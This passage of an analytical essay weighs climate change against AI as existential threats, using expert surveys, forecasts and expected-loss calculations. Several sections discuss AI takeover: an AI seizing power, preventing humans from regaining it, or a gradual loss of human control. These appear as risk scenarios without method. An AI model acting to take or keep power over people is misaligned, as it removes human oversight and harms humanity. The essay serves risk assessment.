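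**Lethal heat.** The IPCC has warned that by the end of the century 50 to 75% of people could be exposed to life-threatening heat and humidity. Most of them would survive if they had shelter, water and electricity. The danger is greatest when disasters combine, such as when a cyclone destroys the power lines that people need for air conditioning just before a heatwave. But heat alone is unlikely to end civilisation everywhere, since much of the world's population and industry is in places with an average temperature of about 13°C.

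Some parts of the climate system have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change continues by itself. Kemp reports that six of sixteen of these systems are likely to pass their thresholds at 1.5 to 2°C of warming, including tropical coral reefs and the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. At 6 to 9°C, the slow loss of the East Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea levels by more than 40 metres. One system can also push another past its threshold. Most of the damage from melting ice would take centuries or longer, which would give people time to move cities, at enormous cost.

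A sudden change in the clouds would be more dangerous. In one model, the low clouds that shade large areas of ocean break up and add about 8°C of warming. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone, gives the threshold as 1,300 ppm of carbon dioxide and notes that the modellers see substantial uncertainties. If each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes 3°C of warming, that concentration would cause 6.6°C even without the loss of clouds, so the world would have to be on a far worse path than the one UNEP projects. The IPCC said in 2009 that human activity had virtually no chance of causing a runaway greenhouse effect that boiled away the oceans, but Kemp thinks newer models leave some doubt.

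**War.** Warming seems to make conflict more likely where governments are weak and ethnic groups are already divided, but nobody knows whether this pattern would hold at much higher temperatures. Kemp and colleagues found that many of the places facing extreme heat are in already fragile states. The worst case is a nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that over 2 billion people could die after one between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States, though other modellers expect much less smoke and therefore less famine. Warming is responsible only for the risk it adds. If the chance of such a war this century were 10% in a stable climate and 12% in a hotter one, warming would account for 2 percentage points.

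**Warming threatens to weaken defences against other disasters.** Kemp and colleagues call a danger *latent* if it is dormant in good times and becomes active in bad ones. For example, suppose countries cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, warming that would otherwise have taken decades could arrive within years, when people were least able to cope.

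Kemp's 2023 chapter includes a story about how warming might lead to human extinction. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, and after a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Tensions rise, nuclear war breaks out and the spraying stops. The few billion survivors face rapid warming and a modified smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory during an evacuation. They can't rebuild industry, partly because earlier generations used up the easily reached coal and oil, and humans eventually die out.

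Kemp offers this as only one speculative example. It needs at least five things to go wrong: severe warming, a dependence on spraying, a nuclear war, an escaped virus and a failure to rebuild. If each had a one-in-five chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about one in 3,000. Other sequences could also end in extinction, so the total risk would be higher, but nobody has listed those sequences or estimated their chances.

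Some historical evidence suggests that a society's condition matters as much as the climate. The Mayan city-state of Caracol went through two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of breakdown, but the other came when the city was already suffering from war and inequality, and coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis.

### The dispute over worst cases

Burgess and colleagues agree with Kemp and colleagues that researchers should study catastrophic warming, but deny that the subject is neglected. By their count, roughly half of the mentions of emissions scenarios in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts refer to the most extreme ones, which most experts now consider implausible. They also warn that frightening forecasts can do harm. Predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child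 policy.

Kemp and colleagues reply that a catastrophe doesn't require extreme emissions. They divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the effects on people, the fragility of societies, and how people react. Even if the layers were independent and each had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it in all five would be 0.99^5, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

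The arithmetic is correct, but the result applies only if failure in any single layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. High emissions become catastrophic only if the climate responds strongly and societies fail to cope. If all five layers had to fail, and each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the risk would be one in ten billion. That is surely too low, because the layers affect each other and a bad enough failure in two or three of them might suffice. The real risk could be almost anywhere between these extremes, and the 99% is itself an assumption. The example shows that small risks add up, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a climate catastrophe is.

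One can take the worst case seriously without knowing its probability. Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016), in *The risk of climate ruin*, compare the world to an insurance company. Regulators make insurers hold enough capital to survive very bad years, however profitable their average year is. Bettis and colleagues suggest that governments should likewise decide how much risk of "climate ruin" to accept and limit emissions accordingly. This is a strong argument for cutting emissions faster, because a small chance of ruin is enough to justify doing so. The argument is compatible with Premise 4, which is only that ruin is unlikely.

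### Whether the question makes sense

Kemp thinks it is a mistake to ask whether climate change is an existential threat. One reason is that "existential" usually refers to the loss of humanity's potential, which people define differently depending on their values. Another is that no single hazard is likely to cause extinction. Warming of 4°C might destroy an unequal world full of hostile nuclear powers but be survivable for a fairer and more cooperative one.

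Kemp also accuses Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill of answering easier questions. Ord asked whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether it would make large-scale farming impossible. Both concluded that it would not. But people could still die out on a partly habitable planet if war and disease followed the heat.

This criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the question meaningless. We can ask instead how much lower the total chance of an existential catastrophe would be if the planet stopped warming. The answer would include nuclear wars that warming helped to start and pandemics that a hotter world couldn't contain, but not disasters that would have happened anyway. We should then read Premise 4 as claiming that this difference is small.

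Kemp does not accept that the risk of extinction is small, and says nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could lead to it. Kemp finds the science writer Mark Lynas's attempt to answer the question the most convincing. Lynas thinks 4°C of warming could threaten a global collapse and 5 to 6°C or more could lead to human extinction. He relies on the geological record, especially the End-Permian extinction, the worst known. Kemp adds that a 2021 analysis found that 5.2°C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction, and that a rise of more than 6°C by the end of this century would be about ten times as fast as the End-Permian warming.

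The geological record is good evidence that such warming would be disastrous for other species. It is weaker evidence about people, who can store grain, move crops and build shelters. But people also depend on farms and trade, which no Permian animal did, so billions could die at temperatures our species would survive.

ÓhÉigeartaigh is more doubtful about extinction. He writes that environmental damage could make civilisation considerably less resilient, but that a direct link to full extinction appears implausible. Like Kemp, he takes combined disasters seriously, but he calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several of these threats together. His review is about extinction, though, so it is less reassuring about a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

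### Ord's reasons for worrying less

Ord lowered his estimate of the existential risk from warming for two reasons. First, emissions are well below RCP 8.5, the highest of the four standard paths climate scientists long worked with and the one many of the direst predictions assumed. By 2024 Ord thought the world was heading somewhere between the two lowest paths. Second, the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity. Much of the risk in his earlier estimate had come from the one-in-six chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C.

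The 2026 projections mostly support Ord on emissions. Burgess and colleagues give a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C for a scenario similar to the second-lowest path. UNEP projects 2.8°C under current policies, which is in the middle of that range, so the world is close to the second-lowest path. It would be clearly between the two lowest paths only if countries met both their pledges and their net-zero targets.

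Kemp is less willing to rule out very high emissions, and cites a study in which fast economic growth gave emissions a more than 35% chance of exceeding RCP 8.5. That estimate now looks much too high, because renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as UNEP projected in its 2015 scenarios, and solar seven times as fast. But this progress depends on policies, which governments can reverse. In 2025 the United States increased its emissions by more than any other country, partly because its power stations burned more coal.

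Ord's point about sensitivity doesn't depend on what governments do, but sensitivity is only the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide in the air. It doesn't determine how much carbon will come from thawing permafrost or burning forests, on top of what people emit. This is why Kemp and colleagues maintain that the world could reach very high temperatures without very high emissions. The IPCC's range also dates from 2021, and a later assessment could widen it again.

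Both of Ord's reasons make 5 or 6°C of warming less likely, but they wouldn't reduce the damage if it happened. With a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C by 2100, the chance of reaching 5°C this century is probably very small. However, temperatures would keep rising after 2100 under current policies, and there is much less research on that period. Premise 4 is therefore probably true for this century but less certain for later ones.

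### How warming could end human dominance

Warming could end human dominance only by destroying what enables people to prevail, such as their numbers, tools, knowledge and ability to act together. It doesn't create a rival to humans or make other animals, such as wolves or gorillas, any better at getting their way against people.

People need little of this to prevail over other animals. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, some twenty times as many as there were 11,000 years ago, when hunters had already helped to wipe out many of the largest land animals. Survivors who still had language, fire and spears would remain the dominant animal wherever they lived. So warming would end dominance in this sense only if it came very close to causing extinction. Even on Lynas's pessimistic view, that would take at least 5 or 6°C.

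The ability to steer the future is much easier to lose. It requires working governments, power grids, and scientists who can find out what is going wrong. A collapse that killed a quarter of humanity could destroy most of that for generations, and Lynas thinks 4°C of warming might be enough to cause one. Such a collapse would be existential only if people never recovered. Survivors would have a harsher climate and less coal and oil within easy reach than the people who built the first cities. But they would also have books, scrap metal, and crops that farmers have improved over thousands of years.

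A hotter climate would make it harder for survivors to rebuild after a collapse, but nothing would be deliberately stopping them. An AI that had taken power might have good reasons to stop people from regaining it. A collapse of the same size would therefore be more likely to be permanent if a hostile AI had caused it.

Some people will lose control of their future at much lower temperatures. If the sea makes an atoll uninhabitable, its people may lose their country because of emissions they had almost no say in. Humans would remain as dominant as before, since the decisions about emissions were made by humans, but that would be no comfort to the islanders.

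## Ranking the two threats

Premise 5 is that losing dominance is a separate threat and that warming is not the top risk. Testing it means comparing the threats' probabilities as well as their outcomes. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0.05% to more than 50%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Ord's estimates and a much lower one

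In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes. Even if the risk from AI were a third of his estimate and the risk from warming three times his estimate, AI would still be about 11 times as likely to cause one.

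Warming would not top Ord's list even without AI. He gave pandemics odds of 1 in 30, according to Broad and Metz, and gave the same odds to unforeseen human-made dangers. So the second half of premise 5 could be true for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

In discussing the risk from AI, Ord focused mostly on an AI system seizing control, but he also mentioned "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" and deliberate misuse. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he didn't say whether his 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers these. If it doesn't, the risk of gradual disempowerment comes on top of the 1 in 10. Ord has since lowered his estimate for warming. For AI he sees many changes but no clear overall direction, so his estimates for the two are probably further apart now.

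Ord didn't show how he had worked out his figures, and James Fodor, a critic of the book, objected that this made them impossible to check. Fodor split the risk from AI into four steps:

1. Within a century, somebody builds AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything (50%).
2. That AI gains enough power to displace humans (10%).
3. It has a reason to do so (10%).
4. It then wipes humans out, or keeps control for good in a way that greatly reduces humanity's potential (10%).

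Fodor's estimates for the steps multiply to 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. That is 1/200 of Ord's figure for AI and half his figure for warming, so warming ranks first on Fodor's numbers. Fodor rated step 2 as unlikely because people such as Stalin rose by taking over existing organisations and winning followers, which takes more than intellect. Fodor also thinks step 4 is unlikely because an AI's goals could change after it took over, so a bad start need not last forever.

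The first step looks much more likely now than when Fodor wrote. If it were certain, the total would double to 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure for warming. Fodor chose the other three figures to represent the word "unlikely", and the result is very sensitive to them. With the first step certain and the rest at 20%, the risk would be 0.8%, eight times Ord's figure. Carlsmith also multiplied a series of steps and got 5% by 2070, a hundred times Fodor's total. Fodor said that nobody should take the exact figures very seriously, and defended them only as easier to check than Ord's.

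### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% for that round, double the 2023 figure, and a mean of 18.3%. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. About a quarter of researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

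The question covers the outcome in premise 3, in which people survive without power, but it combines that outcome with extinction, so nobody can tell how much of the 10% belongs to each. The word "similarly" also means that researchers should have counted life under the guardians only if they thought it as bad as extinction. Their answers therefore mix a forecast of what AI will do with a judgment of how bad that would be.

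AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to build its list. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

Wording clearly affects the answers, though. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, but the answers are 56 years apart, so wording could presumably also change an estimate of risk several times over.

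Survey results also depend on who answers. The median answer to a similar question was about 50% at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, but the respondents had chosen to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. It also cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled one of those problems in November 2026. One success can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, but it suggests that the second group underestimated AI's abilities, though it doesn't show that they would also underestimate its dangers.

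### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Another approach is to ask skilled forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 superforecasters, who had done well at predicting political and economic events, and 89 experts. They argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. In their summary, the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

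The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a new panel in May and June 2026. In September, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presented forecasts from four leading AI models. The table gives each group's median estimate for the period up to 2100.

| Group | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 9.05% | 0.38% |
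| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | No figure given | 3% |
| Experts, 2026 | 5% | 10% | No figure given |
| AI models, 2026 | 12.3% | 19% | No figure given |

The published comparisons contain no separate figure for warming, but the 2026 experts' answers limit how high it could be. Their median estimates are 10% for a catastrophe from any cause and 5% for one from AI, which leaves only about 5% for nuclear war, pandemics, warming and everything else. Subtracting medians is a rough method, but these experts evidently think AI is more likely than warming to kill a tenth of humanity within five years. The five-year limit favours that result, because warming could kill as many people over fifty years without ever counting as a catastrophe.

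The superforecasters' low figure for extinction partly reflects doubts about whether very capable AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, respondents gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence existed by 2070, while their median forecast in the tournament had been 0.225%. The 2026 experts' estimates also depended on the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

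No one can check forecasts for 2100 for a long time, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave AI a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Their success at predicting others might reflect better judgment. But superforecasters are a small group who often discuss these questions with each other, so they may just know what their peers think.

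Some alarming survey results count catastrophes far less severe than an existential one. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A large hurricane can do $100 billion of damage without threatening human dominance.

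### Shorter timelines and warnings from insiders

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly moved its AI forecasts earlier. Earlier in 2026, its lead forecaster moved the date by which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's latest update, published in November, made a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

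These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how dangerous it will be. Someone who accepts them should use the 2026 experts' risk estimate under rapid progress, 10%, instead of their overall estimate of 5%. That doubling matters, but much less than the difference between Ord's and Fodor's estimates.

People inside the industry have given higher figures for worse outcomes. In September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he thought the risk from present models was low but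 worried about much more capable systems that might emerge once AI improved itself.

Hubinger's probability is at least five times the one the 2026 experts gave. His is also for the death of everyone rather than a tenth of humanity, and in less than half the time. He may know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but people who already feared AI may have been the most likely to take jobs like his. His figure is one person's judgment, and he published no calculation behind it. Hinton said in the same week that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

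Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, warned of something closer to the loss of dominance. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Such a loss need not kill anyone, but Christiano gave no numerical probability for it.

Many Americans are worried too. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% that it would escape human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). So at least 10% thought AI was likely to escape control but not to destroy humanity. When a different question was asked in September 2026, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk, according to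 The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). These polls measure how people feel about AI and are poor evidence of how dangerous it is.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1, as Ord estimated. In a share *s* of such catastrophes everyone dies. In the rest, people survive but lose their power for good, which destroys a fraction *d* of the future's value. Then:

*expected loss from AI = 0.1 × [s + (1 − s)d]*

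For warming, take Ord's probability of 0.001 and assume that the whole future is lost, which makes the expected loss 0.001. If extinction makes up a fifth of AI catastrophes, so that *s* is 0.2, the results are:

| What losing power destroys | Expected loss from AI | Multiple of the loss from warming |
|---|---|---|
| All of the future's value (*d* = 1) | 0.1 | 100 |
| A tenth of it (*d* = 0.1) | 0.028 | 28 |
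| None of it (*d* = 0) | 0.02 | 20 |

AI ranks first whenever *s* + (1 − *s*)*d* is more than 0.01. Even if losing power did no harm (*d* = 0), AI would rank first as long as extinction made up more than 1% of AI catastrophes. On these inputs, a person can therefore rank AI above warming without caring about dominance. The values of *s* and *d* are only illustrative, although Greenblatt's guess of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover is close to the value used for *s*.

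Excluding extinctions, the expected loss from losing dominance is 0.1 × 0.8 × *d*, which exceeds warming's 0.001 when *d* is more than 0.0125. To rank losing dominance above warming on this basis, someone who accepts Ord's probabilities needs to believe only that losing power permanently would reduce the future's value by more than about 1%. This is a much weaker claim than premise 3, that most of that value would be lost.

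However, Ord's 1 in 10 is the chance of an *existential* catastrophe, so it should already exclude outcomes in which the future stays good. A small *d* makes sense only for someone who agrees with Ord about what AI will do but disagrees about how bad that would be. The same applies to the AI Impacts survey, whose latest median is also 10%, so the results are the same.

More sceptical estimates make the comparison closer:

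- The 2022 superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 0.0038, nearly four times Ord's figure for warming, before adding anything for people who survive without power.
- The best-scoring fifth of them gave 0.088%, an expected loss of 0.00088, which is slightly *less* than for warming. Here the badness of losing dominance could decide the order. An additional 1% chance of permanent disempowerment that cost a tenth of the future's value would raise the total to 0.00188 and put AI first.
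- Fodor's estimate covers both extinction and lasting control, so the expected loss can't exceed 0.0005 whatever *s* and *d* are. Warming ranks first.

Comparing one group's figure for AI with another person's figure for warming is not quite fair. The superforecasters were far less worried than Ord about both AI and engineered pandemics, so they might have given warming less than 1 in 1,000. Kemp, by contrast, thinks nobody knows enough to call the risk from warming small. Warming would outrank AI in the middle row of the table only if its chance of destroying the whole future were above 2.8%.

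### Counting deaths this century

The calculation so far gives enormous weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Someone who cares mainly about people alive this century could count expected deaths instead, which makes the ranking much less certain.

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would kill 830 million. Multiplying that by the 2026 experts' probabilities gives 17 million expected deaths from AI if progress is slow, 83 million if it is rapid, and 42 million using their overall probability. These are minimums, because some catastrophes would kill far more than a tenth.

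There is no reliable estimate of deaths from warming, but to match AI's overall figure of 42 million, warming would have to kill an average of about 550,000 people a year for 75 years. If it killed 500,000 a year, or about 38 million in all, the two threats would be almost level overall. Warming would rank well above AI if AI progress is slow and well below it if progress is rapid.

Rare disasters could change the order again. Kemp and colleagues describe a climate catastrophe that kills a quarter of humanity, and a 2% chance of it would add 42 million expected deaths to warming's total. The 2022 experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction, which comes to about 250 million expected deaths. Warming would have to kill more than 3 million people a year to match that.

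This method also leaves out the loss of dominance. People who live to 120 under the guardians add nothing to a count of deaths, however little say they have. AI might still rank above global warming, but only because it might kill people.

### What a single number leaves out

Two risks with the same expected loss can call for very different responses. Scientists have measured global warming, and it is already doing harm. Nobody has permanently lost power to AI, and the evidence that this will happen comes from arguments, laboratory tests and comparisons with other animals. A government might reasonably spend more on warming because its harm is already visible, especially when poor people are suffering from it now.

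Timing also matters. Bengio, one of the researchers whose work led to current AI, has said that people had decades to respond to climate change but may not have decades to respond to AI. The 2026 experts, however, place more than half of the risk they see after 2050. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Preparation could still be urgent, because safeguards have to exist before the dangerous systems do. The effects of delay are also harder to predict for AI. Five more years of emissions make the climate hotter by a fairly predictable amount, while five more years of building AI might do no harm or might take people past the last point at which they could turn back.

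Hinton's point that warming has a known remedy can support ranking either threat first. An extra dollar spent on replacing coal will almost certainly do some good, while one spent on aligning superintelligence may achieve nothing. But researchers need to start early on a problem nobody knows how to solve.

The ranking also depends on neglect, meaning how little people are doing about a problem compared with its size. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026), an essay for the Ethics Centre in Australia, contrasts the institutions that deal with each risk. Climate efforts include the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions, and laws that make large companies disclose their climate risks. For loss of control over AI, Chatonsky found a few underfunded safety institutes, some voluntary commitments and a small community of researchers.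 The essay calls for a UN panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, with a new assessment perhaps every six months.

The contrast is broadly right, though governments had taken some action. Two weeks before the essay appeared, the United States suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* estimates that companies and others spend between $200 and $1,200 on making AI more powerful for every dollar spent on making it safer, depending on how one counts.

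Extra money may not do the most good on the larger threat, because its effect also depends on how neglected each threat is. The 2022 superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, yet they gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000. In the survey after the tournament, they put nuclear weapons first when asked to imagine spending $50 billion in a world where nobody was working on any of these risks. Similarly, someone could believe that warming is the greater threat and still want the next researcher to work on AI.

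Chatonsky's essay doesn't choose between the two. It calls climate the "stronger known risk" and AI an uncertain risk that might turn out to dominate, and recommends treating climate as an urgent certainty and AI as a bet on preventing the worst. This is sensible advice for a government that can afford both, but it gives little help to one that has to cut a budget.

### Are the probabilities just guesses?

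The most damaging objection to all these sums is that the probabilities have no basis. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* considers how a forecaster might justify one. Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents to similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics as well as past impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how societies and superintelligent machines would behave. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and writing it as a percentage can make it look like a measurement.

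The essay adds that governments owe an explanation to the people their policies burden. A company told not to release an AI model openly could fairly ask why, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is a poor answer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

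This objection is right that the numbers are imprecise. There is no good reason to prefer 10% to 5%, and a ranking that depended on that difference would be worthless. But the objection applies to warming too. Physics gives good estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon will cause, but no estimate of whether civilisation would recover from a collapse at 5°C. Ord's 1 in 1,000 for warming is also a judgment. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that anything able to cause human extinction must be either historically very rare or entirely new, so deep uncertainty affects the whole subject. Anyone who rejects all such numbers cannot claim that either AI or warming is the greater existential threat. They are left with the harm that warming is already doing, which does not depend on a forecast.

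A ranking can hold even with very bad estimates if the gap is large enough. With *s* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.1, AI ranks above Ord's figure for warming as long as the chance of an AI catastrophe is above roughly 0.4%. The useful question is whether someone can be confident that the chance is lower than that. Fodor would say yes, while most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey would say no. Neither side can prove its answer, but this is easier to argue about than whether the chance is 9% or 11%.

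Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that nobody can test a forecast of human extinction by waiting, but that people can observe smaller losses of money and life, which might provide some evidence about larger ones. The 2026 experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such events came much sooner or more often than forecasters expected, that would be a reason to revisit their estimates of greater disasters. These events may be weak evidence about a loss of dominance, though, because a gradual loss might involve no accidents.

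### Does the ranking distract people?

Harford also thinks that attention to AI is distracting people from other dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He writes that the most dangerous risks are those people stop noticing because they are worrying about something else. If he is right, arguing that AI outranks warming could do harm even if the claim is true, by weakening support for policies that are known to work.

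The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a narrower version of this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. People remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

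That is good evidence against the simple idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. But Hoes and Gilardi did not test concern about the climate. They also measured what people said after reading a few headlines, whereas Harford's complaint is about months of news coverage. Politicians may be easier to distract than the public, because a parliament has limited time to pass laws. Nobody seems to have tested whether warnings about AI have displaced any climate legislation.

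### How the two threats interact

AI and global warming can each make the other better or worse, which a ranking of separate threats leaves out. The most direct link is electricity, since the computers that run AI often use power from coal or gas. IDM reports that experts in the MIT study gave five AI risks, including harm to the environment, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even assuming cost-effective precautions.

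AI's electricity use could still have a small effect on global temperature. At today's level, five years of carbon dioxide emissions add about 0.1°C. If AI caused 2% of those emissions for the next 75 years, it would add about 0.03°C. If AI also cut emissions by 5%, by helping engineers run power grids better or design cheaper batteries, it would prevent more than twice the emissions it caused. Both percentages are invented, and AI's share could grow, but they suggest that how people use AI may matter more for the climate than how much electricity it uses.

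Damage to institutions may be more serious. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI progresses rapidly, the 2026 experts see a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. An authoritarian government could ignore citizens whose homes were flooding, though it could also impose a carbon tax that voters would have rejected. Either way, countries that trusted each other less would find it harder to agree to cut emissions or limit AI.

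Warming could in turn make people more likely to lose control of AI. A government facing floods and food shortages might hand emergency decisions to machines because it needed answers quickly, and might lack the staff to check them. If it never got its authority back, the loss would have depended on both the emergency caused by warming and the availability of AI. Counting the whole loss under both threats would count it twice, and ranking one cause above the other would be pointless because removing either would have prevented it.
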